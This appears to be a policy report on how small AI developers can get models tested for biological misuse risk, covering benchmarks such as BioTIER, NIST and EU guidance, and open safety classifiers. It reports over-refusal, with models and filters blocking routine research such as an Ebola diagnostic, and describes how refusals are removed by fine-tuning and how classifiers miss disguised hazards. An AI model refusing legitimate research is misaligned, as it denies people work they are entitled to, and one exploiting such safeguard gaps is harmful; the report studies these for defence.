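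Information about the US government's testing of AI models may be getting harder to find. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research, with staff reporting to the White House. The White House finished a separate voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, which makes it hard for small developers to apply.

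Another NIST project might suit small developers better. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. If those areas came to include dangerous biology, a developer could get a comparable score without negotiating an engagement.

UK AISI helps smaller developers mainly through tools and research. SecureBio, like Reflection, used the institute's Inspect platform to run BioTIER. In October the institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reported on a safeguard for protein models, which university groups often build. That research may help a professor decide how to train a model, but the institute does not appear to run a biological testing service that small developers can apply to.

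The EU AI Office has bought biological expertise for its own use. A consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the part of a Commission tender that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt existing tests, such as its virology questions, for the Commission, write new ones to fill gaps, and check the tests' quality by measuring how well people do on them. A smaller developer whose model falls in the Act's upper tier might face these tests during an inspection, but the contract is not meant to help it prepare.

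The same few specialists work for both AI developers and public bodies. SecureBio works for OpenAI, has worked for the US government and is now working for the Commission. Nemesys Insights, which designed the scoring for Reflection's trial, belongs to the same European consortium as SecureBio. A new public service would have to hire from this pool or train new specialists.

### BioTIER, a test that developers can ask for

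BioTIER is the closest thing to a biological test available to all developers. SecureBio gives access on request to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers, according to its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The test measures what a model will answer, regardless of its knowledge.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand and approved over three rounds of review. For 249 of them, the information requested is so dangerous that a model should withhold it from practically everyone. Another 149 concern legitimate but risky research, which a model should refuse to discuss with the general public but could discuss with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some were deliberately written to be close to the boundary, and a model should answer them all. A model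 that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the 398 hazardous prompts and zero on the harmless ones.

The team ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. Refusal rates for the hazardous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was also more cautious with the harmless prompts, answering only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%.

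None of the open-weight models refused half of the hazardous prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%, and the next two refused 37.1% and 33.4%. This finding is probably out of date, because when Reflection ran the same prompts in the autumn, Beam refused 64.6% and another open model, Muse Glimmer, refused 77.1%.

But Reflection's run also scored gpt-oss-120b at 61.3%, 14 points higher than Marshall and colleagues found for the same model. Reflection used three attempts per prompt instead of ten, and a different jury of models, including gpt-oss-120b itself, to judge the answers. It isn't clear which difference mattered more. If a run by SecureBio lowered Beam's score by the same 14 points, Beam would refuse about half the hazardous prompts, compared with about 63% for Muse Glimmer. Developers who run a shared test themselves can therefore get scores that aren't comparable.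 A provider could avoid this by running the test for them or fixing every setting.

Running one test on many models also reveals problems that a single developer would miss. Most of the 52 models answered everything in one group of dangerous prompts, which Marshall and colleagues do not identify. That group also accounted for more than 40% of the mistakes made by each of the four most cautious models. A start-up that saw only its own model fail on these prompts might attribute the failure to a peculiarity of the model's training.

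DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and combining the answers of six models raised the total only to 388. Anyone refused by a careful start-up's model can use a permissive one instead, so making the start-up's model stricter adds little public protection unless that model is more capable than the permissive ones.

BioTIER does not test whether an answer is correct or useful to an attacker. Its prompts are single questions in English, and it does not include jailbreaks. For an open-weight model, the score applies only to the copy the developer released. BioTIER also cannot assess protein models.

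### Who should build the tests

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, sets out four ways to get tests built. Its starting point is that companies have much of the expertise but also a reason to write tests that their models will pass. Independent evaluators have a weaker version of this conflict of interest if they depend on companies' fees.

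| Who builds the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks | An example or likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Secrecy, independence | Expensive, does not build up outside expertise | Tests that need classified data |
| An institute with contractors | Specialist knowledge, easy oversight | Expensive, needs coordination | DualChem |
| Independent groups with grants | Room to experiment, replication | Weaker quality control and public accountability | BioTIER |
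| AI companies | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest | OpenAI's test with unpublished results |

In October, Scale AI published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. The same arrangement could produce a biological test.

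Thurnherr and colleagues choose between the routes by first asking who has the expertise, money, security clearance and access to models needed to build the test, and then which of those candidates would be fast enough and independent enough for the risk. For a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, they choose government institutes, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model. For studies of whether a model helps people with unclassified information, they would fund several independent groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

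They expected studies of the second type to be relatively cheap. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later cost $1.9 million, so the estimate holds at best for studies done at a computer. One of the memo's co-authors, Seth Donoughe, leads SecureBio's AI team, which readers may want to consider when weighing the memo's recommendation to fund independent groups. The reasoning still seems right for most of what small developers need, because little of it is secret and a test that works on any model can serve hundreds of developers.

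Small developers can't realistically use the company route, because they have no virologists. The memo's suggestion that public bodies act as brokers between evaluators and AI companies, negotiating access on the evaluators' behalf, would help them more. The suggestion is meant for large companies, but a broker could also match a start-up with an evaluator and give both a standard contract.

### Whom to test first

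A service whose teams can each handle perhaps 20 engagements a year has to turn most applicants away or send them to self-service tests. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that the US centre should concentrate on risks that could lead to a pandemic. Running dozens of tests for every kind of biological harm would cost too much to sustain and could draw attention to lesser dangers.

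Hopkins is also clearer than the others about smaller developers. Writing soon after the White House published its AI plan in July 2025, she asks the centre to identify the biological AI models that deserve testing and then approach their developers to offer help. The centre would consider each model's training data, generality, ability to work with other models, and other features, as well as its size. She thought very few models would qualify at the time.

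Her example of a large biological model is Evo 2, which took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about one forty-fourth of the threshold in the American state laws. A service that chose its clients by computing power would probably never test such a model, even though the model might increase the worst possible harm more than a much bigger chatbot would.

The service should also consider whether a release can be reversed, since a test can't help an open-weight developer close a gap after release. A sensible queue would therefore start with open-weight models that beat existing open models on the cheap biological benchmarks, and with biological models trained on data about dangerous pathogens. Hosted start-ups would come next. Firms that fine-tune someone else's model would mostly run BioTIER and question sets themselves, and the service would work with them directly only if their scores changed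 sharply.

### Voluntary or required

A voluntary service attracts developers who already care about safety, and the ones who don't apply may need it more. Once a model is released, though, testers don't need anyone's permission. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models without having to work with each developer. A public service could do the same for every notable open-weight release. The results would come too late to fix the model, but users and the next developer would know what to expect.

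SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes both requirements and rewards for testing. The US government would require an independent biological evaluation of any model that it buys or uses, and developers that submit to testing and deal with the risks it uncovers would get some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also wants standard tests, so that scores can be compared across models, and a national system to keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

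SecureBio's proposal is about frontier models and does not say how a small supplier would pay for an evaluation. A start-up that wanted to sell a modest model to a federal agency would need one too. Without a free or subsidised service, the purchasing rule could become the sort of entry barrier that critics complain about.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center by a team led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, goes further. It recommends compulsory biosecurity tests before release for models above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability. A federal body such as CAISSI would write the standards. The capability threshold could cover small biological models that the state laws leave out, but the paper's main recommendations don't mention help for their developers.

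The incentives are all for organisations that already carry out independent audits and thorough red-teaming, which puts small firms at a disadvantage. They include tax credits, preference in government purchasing, protection from liability and priority access to federal testbeds. A firm that cannot afford an audit would therefore have low priority at the public facility that might replace one. A separate Belfer Center paper recommends licensed private auditors, who would enforce outcomes set by government. That could increase the supply of testers, but a small developer would presumably have to pay them.

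It makes sense for the service to start by offering small developers free, voluntary testing before release and by independently testing open-weight models after release. A legislature could make testing compulsory once the service can handle the demand. If testing were compulsory while the queue was six months long, small developers would have to wait six months to release a model, while large companies with their own evaluators might not.

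### What a pass should mean

Developers will want something they can show to customers. Virginia has ordered a study of voluntary checks in which independent expert bodies would award a seal of approval to AI systems that meet safety benchmarks. A seal is easy to understand, but for biological safety it could mislead people, mainly because products change after they are tested.

Marshall and colleagues retested four hosted models weeks or months after first testing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's barely changed. If the pass mark had been 60%, Gemini would have gone from fail to pass and GPT-5.5 from pass to fail.

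SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) also found changes in the other direction. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while its refusal rate for hazardous prompts barely changed. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly and publishes the scores, which is more useful than a certificate issued at launch.

Frequent retesting also addresses a problem that participants repeatedly raised at a January workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), which is that testing in general lags behind the growth of models' capabilities. A small hosted developer could rerun BioTIER automatically after every change to its model or classifier, and ask for an expert only when a score moved by more than a few points.

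Users alter open-weight models, so a pass on the original copy would be very weak evidence that the copies an attacker would use are safe. The service should also report how the model behaves after cheap fine-tuning.

The provider must also decide what to compare a model with. A public service that copied Reflection's standard would never have to fail a model for being as dangerous as its peers. If each new model were only slightly more dangerous than the last, all of them could pass while the total risk rose. The service could avoid this by reporting how the model compares both with other models and with fixed measures such as expert scores or trials with people.

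A useful result might read: "On 3 March, this version, with these safeguards, refused 82% of hazardous prompts and answered 97% of harmless ones. We did not test jailbreaks or other languages. It should be retested after any change to the weights or classifier." This would be less attractive on a website than a seal of approval, but customers could use it to check whether the product on sale is the one that SecureBio or another tester evaluated.

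### How large a public service would have to be

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives the most detailed budget for expanded government testing in the United States. It proposes enlarging the existing centre into "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff. Setting it up would cost $155 million to $275 million, and running it would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. The existing centre's budget was about $10 million a year in mid-2025.

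Much of the money would go toward security. To test a company's model thoroughly, the centre may need to hold the weights itself, and a foreign state might try to steal them. The memo therefore calls for a highly secure computing facility cut off from outside networks. The cluster could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips. CAISI+ would also warn the president about urgent AI threats and do basic research on making AI reliable.

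None of this is aimed at smaller developers, and they would need only a fraction of it. An open-weight model that will be on the internet next month doesn't need a highly secure testing facility, though the test questions and any dangerous answers still need protection. If each engagement cost $200,000, an invented figure, a tenth of the lowest proposed annual budget would pay for about 33 engagements with small developers. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also asks Congress to fund the existing centre's work on AI and biology, along with NIST's. The centre would probably spend extra money on more tests of the five companies that already have agreements, unless its mandate reserved some of it for others.

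A different plan from the same organisation might reach small developers sooner, because it could begin with existing evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, and keep companies from choosing their own. Its main aim is independence, but the clearinghouse could also assign some evaluators to a university team or a ten-person start-up.

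## Publishing evaluation guidance that a small team can follow

A testing service that can take only a few dozen clients a year leaves most developers to test their own models. Written guidance saves a small team from having to pay a specialist to decide which threats to test for, which tests are enough, what to record, and when to stop.

The most useful part of the guidance is probably a rule for when to stop testing. A start-up that gets a worrying score on a virology benchmark doesn't know whether to spend another $1,000 or $100,000. Without a rule, a careful firm may overspend, and a careless one may stop at the first reassuring result.

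Guidance can also add costs if it makes the largest laboratories' practices the minimum for everyone. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, for example, defines "best practice" as whatever developers of the most advanced models accept as best, and "state of the art" as work that goes beyond it. Developers that sign the Code promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and may use a less advanced method only if it conclusively rules out the risk. If OpenAI or Google adopts a more expensive kind of trial, the standard may therefore rise for a start-up in the same legal tier. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may also shape what people expect of developers outside Europe.

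### NIST's draft guidelines

The main American document is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, which is voluntary guidance from the centre now called CAISI. The second version came out in January 2025, and the document is still a draft nearly two years later. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a related draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

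Under AI 800-1, the developer starts before training by picking "proxy models", which are released models with similar abilities, and looking for evidence of how people have misused them. It then writes threat profiles that each name who might misuse the model, the steps that person would have to complete, which of those steps the model could help with, and the harm that could follow. The developer also estimates how much risk the model adds beyond what existing tools allow.

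NIST recommends starting with cheap automated tests, which can indicate that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. The developer pays for more precise tests only if the cheap ones are inconclusive or worrying. This could save a small firm a lot of money, but models that beat experts on the cheap tests, as those in Reflection's comparison did, would still need the more precise ones.

The advice on red-teaming has held up better. Developers should compare their testers' skills, time and resources with those of a realistic attacker, and compensate for any shortfall by making the testers' job easier. For example, a firm that can afford only two biologists could give them a version of the model without safeguards.

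NIST's guidelines include a 16-page appendix that applies them to chemical and biological misuse. NIST accepts that developers may lack the expertise to assess these risks, and that a developer's size and resources may affect how it follows the guidelines. That flexibility mostly helps a team that already knows which steps it can safely skip. The guidelines cover broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters, so an academic team with a small protein model gets less help. NIST notes that people can also misuse smaller, specialised models, but leaves them out of scope.

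### The EU Code and its easier terms

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is more demanding than NIST's draft, but applies only to models in the AI Act's upper tier. Every signatory must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, even if it thinks its model is harmless. The signatory defines capability levels in advance, tests the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin, and sends the European AI Office a Model Report.

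Testers need qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience. They should also have enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, which is longer than SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took.

Small and medium-sized firms, and companies slightly above that size, get some easier terms:

- They can put less detail in the Model Report if they lack the capacity to write more.
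- One board member can oversee risk, where a large company would normally use a committee or an independent body.
- They can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations, both before and after release.

The first two reduce paperwork but don't change the testing. The third could be worth much more, but under the Code the Office only "may" provide support, so a start-up can't rely on it. If there were a free public testing service, the Office could send such firms there. The service could also easily meet the Code's requirement that outside evaluators not depend financially on the developer.

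A firm that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one. It then has to count the missing test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is hard to follow without help. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a whole report on one of the Code's ten commitments, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing risk. The report includes a legal analysis and a checklist, and a ten-person firm would mostly need the checklist.

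Developers of biological models have a more basic problem, since they can't be sure whether the Act's upper tier includes them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, by Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), examines a large protein model and calls the Act's wording ambiguous. They think it would be desirable for the upper tier's duties to apply to developers of such models. If regulators agreed, those developers would need a version of the Code written for models that don't answer questions in words.

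### Relying on a similar model's assessment

The provision with the most to offer a newcomer is in an appendix to the Code. A developer can classify its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, and skip some of the work. The reference must either have been on the market before 10 July 2025, when the Commission published the Code, or have completed the full assessment. The developer must also know the reference well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

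1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small ones that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in design, capabilities or safeguards would materially raise the risk.

If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to hire outside evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report, and if the model qualifies for every risk, it can skip the six-monthly updates. It must still identify the risks, evaluate the model itself, add safeguards and justify to the AI Office the comparison it relies on. The provision could therefore remove most of a newcomer's need to buy outside expertise, but not most of its total work.

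As written, the provision on reference models favours established firms. The European Commission presumes that a developer knows its own earlier models well enough to use them as references, so OpenAI has many to choose from, while a start-up releasing its first model has none of its own. The start-up can use another company's model if it has the parameters and all the other information needed for a full assessment, but a competitor has little reason to share these.

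A public provider could ask an open-weight developer that has completed the full assessment to share its file, in confidence, with newcomers. One file might serve dozens of firms. The provider could not create a new reference model by itself, because the AI Office must have received a Model Report for any reference model released since July 2025.

The comparison would still fail for some models. Beam had the top score on human-pathogen questions, so Reflection would have found it hard to choose a reference from the other models it tested. An open-weight laboratory can't use a hosted model as its reference if that model's safety depends on classifiers. Two models with equal scores also may not be equally dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes recent evaluations in which AI agents selected and operated several biological tools. A lightweight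 set of questions could easily miss a difference in that ability.

The reference model can also lose its status after the developer's model is released. The developer then has six months to find another reference or do all the work it skipped. Those six months are little help to an open-weight laboratory, which can't recall its model, so it should rely on the provision only when its model is clearly weaker than the reference.

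### What the large companies' own lists offer

The Frontier Model Forum, the large AI companies' industry body, has published lists of tests and safeguards. Its brief on evaluations starts from companies' safety frameworks, which set the capability levels at which a model may need closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards into five groups and gives the limitations of each technique. The last column of the table below applies these groups to a developer that publishes its model weights.

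| Kind of safeguard | Example | Use in biological AI models | Value once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting capabilities | Filtering training data | Increasingly common | Some, though further training may restore the knowledge |
| Shaping behaviour | Training to refuse | Only theorised | Weak, because fine-tuning can remove it |
| Detecting misuse | Classifiers, account monitoring | Only theorised | None on copies run elsewhere |
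| Controlling access | Identity checks, staged release | Widely used | None, though a staged release can delay publication |
| Supporting other defences | Sharing information with governments | Not specified | Unchanged |

A small team can choose from these options, and the limitations may save it from paying for one that won't work. For example, "unlearning" tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that people can often reverse it with modest effort.

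The list would make a poor minimum standard. Refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers appear in the safety frameworks of all the Forum's member companies, while data filtering appears in only some. A customer who expected every supplier to use the safeguards common to all the large companies would push an open-weight laboratory towards those least effective for its models. The Forum says its list is not prescriptive, but a purchasing department may still treat it as a set of requirements.

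### What GovAI would add

GovAI, a research organisation, published two reports in 2026 that would make biological safety claims easier to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026), published in June, makes seven recommendations based on four principles.

The first principle is that results should be comparable across developers. Developers would report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with a false-positive rate and separate results for each category of biological risk. They would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do once they are bypassed. A small firm could get much of the benchmark data from BioTIER, but would probably need skilled testers to try to bypass the safeguards and assess what the model can then do.

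The second principle is that developers should judge safeguards separately for each way they offer a model. An open-weight laboratory with its own chat website would need at least two reports, one for the website and one for the downloadable weights. Separate reports add work, but they would stop the laboratory from using a good score for the website to advertise the weights.

Under the other principles, developers would specify how safeguards get stronger as a model gives more uplift, and how they reassess those safeguards after new findings. They would also offer vetted researchers fuller access, with extra oversight if they relax the model's restrictions. Vetting is a lot to ask of a start-up with a handful of biologist customers, but a shared verification service would make it more realistic.

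Sudarshan and Righetti also sketch "safeguard levels", which would combine results on the model, access controls and monitoring into one rating against different kinds of attacker. Customers would find such a rating easy to use. But if it weighted monitoring heavily, an open-weight model might never reach a high level, however weak its biological capabilities. A fair scheme would show the model's capabilities next to its safeguard level.

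The second report, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, came out in October. It argues that the current rules give developers so much discretion that the AI Office can't easily compare their biological evaluations. Of its nine recommendations, GovAI gives priority to five areas, which would ask different things of a small firm in the upper tier:

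- Test the model as vetted users will get it. This costs nothing extra if the firm has no such programme.
- Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release. A hosted start-up can watch its accounts, but an open-weight laboratory can only follow public forums, software repositories and reports from others.
- Report how well the safeguards work and how well they resist attack. This is the most expensive request for a firm without red-teamers.
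- Decide in advance which response follows when a model crosses each capability threshold. This mostly takes staff time, once a specialist has helped to set the thresholds.
- Report uplift in a standard format. A template would make this cheaper than inventing a report, but the firm still needs results to put in it.

Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. GovAI points out that the Commission also draws on the Code when judging the alternatives that non-signatories choose, so a small firm can't avoid the Code's influence by declining to sign it. If the Office adopts these recommendations, it should publish a filled-in example for a small developer along with the requirements.

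### A ten-person laboratory follows the guidance

Suppose a ten-person laboratory plans to publish the weights of a general-purpose model. The model is below the EU's upper tier, but a drug company wants evidence of testing before using it. The laboratory follows the order of steps in NIST's guidance and borrows some of the Code's rules. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | What the laboratory does itself | What it still has to buy |
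|---|---|---|
| List the threats | Adapts published threat profiles to its model | Two days of a biosecurity specialist, who also helps to set the limits |
| Choose reference models | Collects scores for three open-weight models | Nothing |
| Set limits | Writes down which scores would lead to more tests or a delay | Nothing more |
| Run cheap tests | Tests the original model and a copy with its refusals removed | Two days of a specialist to interpret the results |
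| Test with experts, if necessary | Provides access and fixes weaknesses | Four biologists for ten days |
| Decide on release | Gives the final say to a board member who did not train the model | Nothing |
| Publish a summary | Writes up methods, scores and limitations | One day of a specialist to remove hazardous details |

Before training, while it can still change the training data, the laboratory lists two main threats: a novice who wants step-by-step help, and a trained biologist who removes the model's refusals and connects it to design tools. It also decides to pay for expert testing if the model beats the best reference by more than two points on any set of biology questions.

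The model scores lower than the reference on three sets and four points higher on virology troubleshooting, so the laboratory hires the biologists. Their 45 days of work cost $54,000, at $1,200 a day. If the virology score had been within the limit, the laboratory would have needed five days, for $6,000. A badly chosen limit would either waste $48,000 or let a dangerous model through, and the laboratory has no biologist on staff who can choose a good one. Developers also define their own capability levels under the Code. A public body could help small firms a great deal by publishing recommended limits for specific tests and updating them every few months.

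The laboratory can write the summary using STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts. Large companies could use it too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the standard and found that each included useful details missing from the others. The laboratory should keep the test questions and any dangerous answers out of the public version.

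### Should following guidance bring legal protection?

A small firm would have a stronger reason to follow guidance if doing so protected it in court or from a regulator. The EU offers limited protection of this kind. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories that follow the Code can use it to show compliance, with less administration and more legal certainty. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory broke the law.

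Protection from lawsuits, which SecureBio favours, would go further. It would help firms that can't afford a long legal dispute and might reassure their investors and insurers. A ten-person laboratory couldn't pay for the damage from an epidemic anyway, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak substitute for testing before release.

The main argument against protection from liability is that guidance goes out of date quickly. A developer could follow AI 800-1 perfectly, rely on a benchmark that no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, and still claim protection. Victims would also lose a way to get compensation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists liability and redress among ten gaps in AI regulation, alongside stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

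As a reasonable compromise, courts could presume that a developer took proper care if it followed the current version of recognised guidance and kept records to prove it. The developer would lose that presumption if it hid a bad result or ignored a specific warning, and regulators would keep any power they have to stop a release. Open-weight developers should have to show that they tested altered copies of a model as well as the original.

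Legislators should offer this protection only once small firms can get the necessary tests free or cheaply. Otherwise it would put those firms at the same disadvantage that the Belfer Center's proposed incentives would.

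## Supplying open safety classifiers for biology

A start-up that serves its own model will usually need a safety classifier, and probably can't afford to build a good one. Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and others give away general-purpose classifiers that cost little to run. But when LatchBio, a biotechnology software company, tried six free classifiers on biology problems in August 2026, none reliably distinguished hazardous requests from ordinary research.

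### How a classifier fits around a model

An input classifier checks the user's request before the model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. If either flags something, the developer's software can refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model, or alert an investigator. Anthropic uses both kinds and calls them Constitutional Classifiers. They cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to a summary in *Exstill* (2026).

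Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to block. Mistral's technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), explains the method for its classifier of that name. The developer writes a yes/no question, such as whether a message promotes violence, and the classifier works out how strongly it favours each answer. If the raw values for the two answers are z_yes and z_no, the score is

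s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. Mistral blocks above 0.5. A developer that lowers the threshold to 0.2 will catch more threats and also block more legitimate requests. Only a better classifier can improve both.

The right threshold depends on who the customers are. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, it diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model so that people in other fields could start using Fable 5. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that a later change cut these diversions by about 85%. A start-up that sells mainly to biologists could not have launched this way, because it would have had almost nothing to sell.

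### What training one takes

Training starts with a written policy on what to block. The developer then needs examples of requests that do and don't break the policy, especially borderline ones. Anthropic has a language model write many of these from the policy. That saves labour, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide where the boundary lies.

Mistral trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million samples, mostly from public datasets on subjects such as hate speech and jailbreaks. A language model produced 4.4 million of the samples by rewriting harmless text to break one rule but not a similar one. Only two of the 73 categories used for those rewrites concern weapons of any kind, and none of Mistral's benchmarks is devoted to biology.

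Specialist subjects are hard even for a classifier designed to cover them. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's system wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a broad exam, but 26% of those from a much harder, expert-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. Researchers ask the most technical questions, so they are likely to suffer most from a small classifier's mistakes.

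### LatchBio's test of six open classifiers

LatchBio took its problems from the benchmark *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. In one of these, the user asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only its sequence reveals that it is a toxin.

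LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six classifiers on 33 of the hazardous tasks and 40 of the routine ones. LatchBio pasted the data files into the requests, ran each classifier three times on each task and took the majority verdict. Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accept written policies, so the company gave them a paragraph on biological weapons. The other four used their built-in categories.

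| Classifier | Maker | Hazardous tasks caught | Routine tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 76% | 55% |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | About 33% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 24% | 28% |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Not given | 35% |
| Nemotron | Nvidia | 9% | 12% |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting | Mistral | 24% | More than 50% |

LatchBio doesn't give WildGuard's catch rate directly. The table's figure follows from LatchBio's statement that WildGuard matched Shieldstral's best total of 40 correct answers out of 73.

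A classifier that let everything through would also score forty. Llama Guard 4 had the best overall score, 58%, barely above the 55% for letting everything through. LatchBio reports an overall score of about 28% for Nemotron, but that must be a mistake if its other figures are right, since catching 9% of the threats and accepting 88% of the routine work gives 52%.

Shieldstral gave the hazardous tasks an average score of 0.005 and the routine ones 0.072, so on average it rated the hazardous tasks as safer. A randomly chosen hazardous task had a 41% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen routine one, compared with 50% if the scores were random. With so few tasks, 41% is not clearly different from 50%, so it is safer to conclude that the ranking was useless here than that it was reliably backwards. In either case, no threshold could make the classifier useful on these tasks, and the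 threshold that gave the most correct answers accepted every task.

The classifiers seem to have reacted to alarming words. Five of the six refused a malaria gene drive, a toolkit for engineering *Salmonella*, a study of how a meningitis virus binds, and a DNA construct for a mouse model of multiple sclerosis. Four refused an Ebola diagnostic test.

The classifiers' labels were often wrong even when the verdict was right. Llama Guard 4 has a category that covers biological weapons, but across repeated runs it applied that category 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to real hazards. It mostly flagged the hazards as "Code Interpreter Abuse", perhaps because the requests contained scripts or sequence files. If so, it may catch fewer hazards in requests without such files. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria gene drive "Sexual Content". A start-up that sorted its alerts by label would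 send many of them to the wrong person.

OpenAI's classifier writes out its reasoning, which makes its mistakes easier to diagnose. It usually mentioned that the work could be dual-use, but it classified the hazardous tasks as harmless in 84% of runs, in at least one case without analysing the biological data. It identified a defensive purpose in the gene drive task but still refused it, because under LatchBio's policy defensive work was safe only if it gave no "uplift". LatchBio reports results for only one wording of the policy, and clearer wording might have prevented that error.

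### How much weight the test can bear

LatchBio has a commercial interest in the result. According to its *Latch Biosecurity*, the company sells benchmarks, audits and red-teaming to AI laboratories. It published its method and policy, but access to the full task set is restricted, so few outsiders can repeat the test.

The tasks were also deliberately hard. Their writers avoided obvious warning words and hid the hazards in data that the classifiers had no tools to look up. Most of these classifiers weren't designed to reason about biology, and LatchBio tested them only on inputs, although an output classifier might have noticed a dangerous answer. Input length may also partly explain the result for Mistral's classifier, because pasted sequence files can be very long and *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) lists longer documents among the things Mistral is still working on.

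The sample was also small. The 95% confidence interval for Llama Guard 4's catch rate, based on 33 tasks, runs from about 59% to 87%. The interval for its refusal rate on routine work, based on 40 tasks, runs from about 40% to 69%.

Still, commercial systems have made similar mistakes. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and software from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for hazardous ones. Nearly every system refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model could reason about the request.

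Mistral does not appear to have replied publicly to LatchBio. xAI did respond to a later test on the original benchmark, saying in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) that its Grok 4.6 was the strongest model tested at refusing disguised hazards while still completing routine work. LatchBio agreed and found a significant improvement over earlier versions. That result covers a large model with all its safeguards, so it isn't evidence that the free classifiers work, but it does suggest that developers can make progress on these tasks.

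### Ten harmful requests in a million

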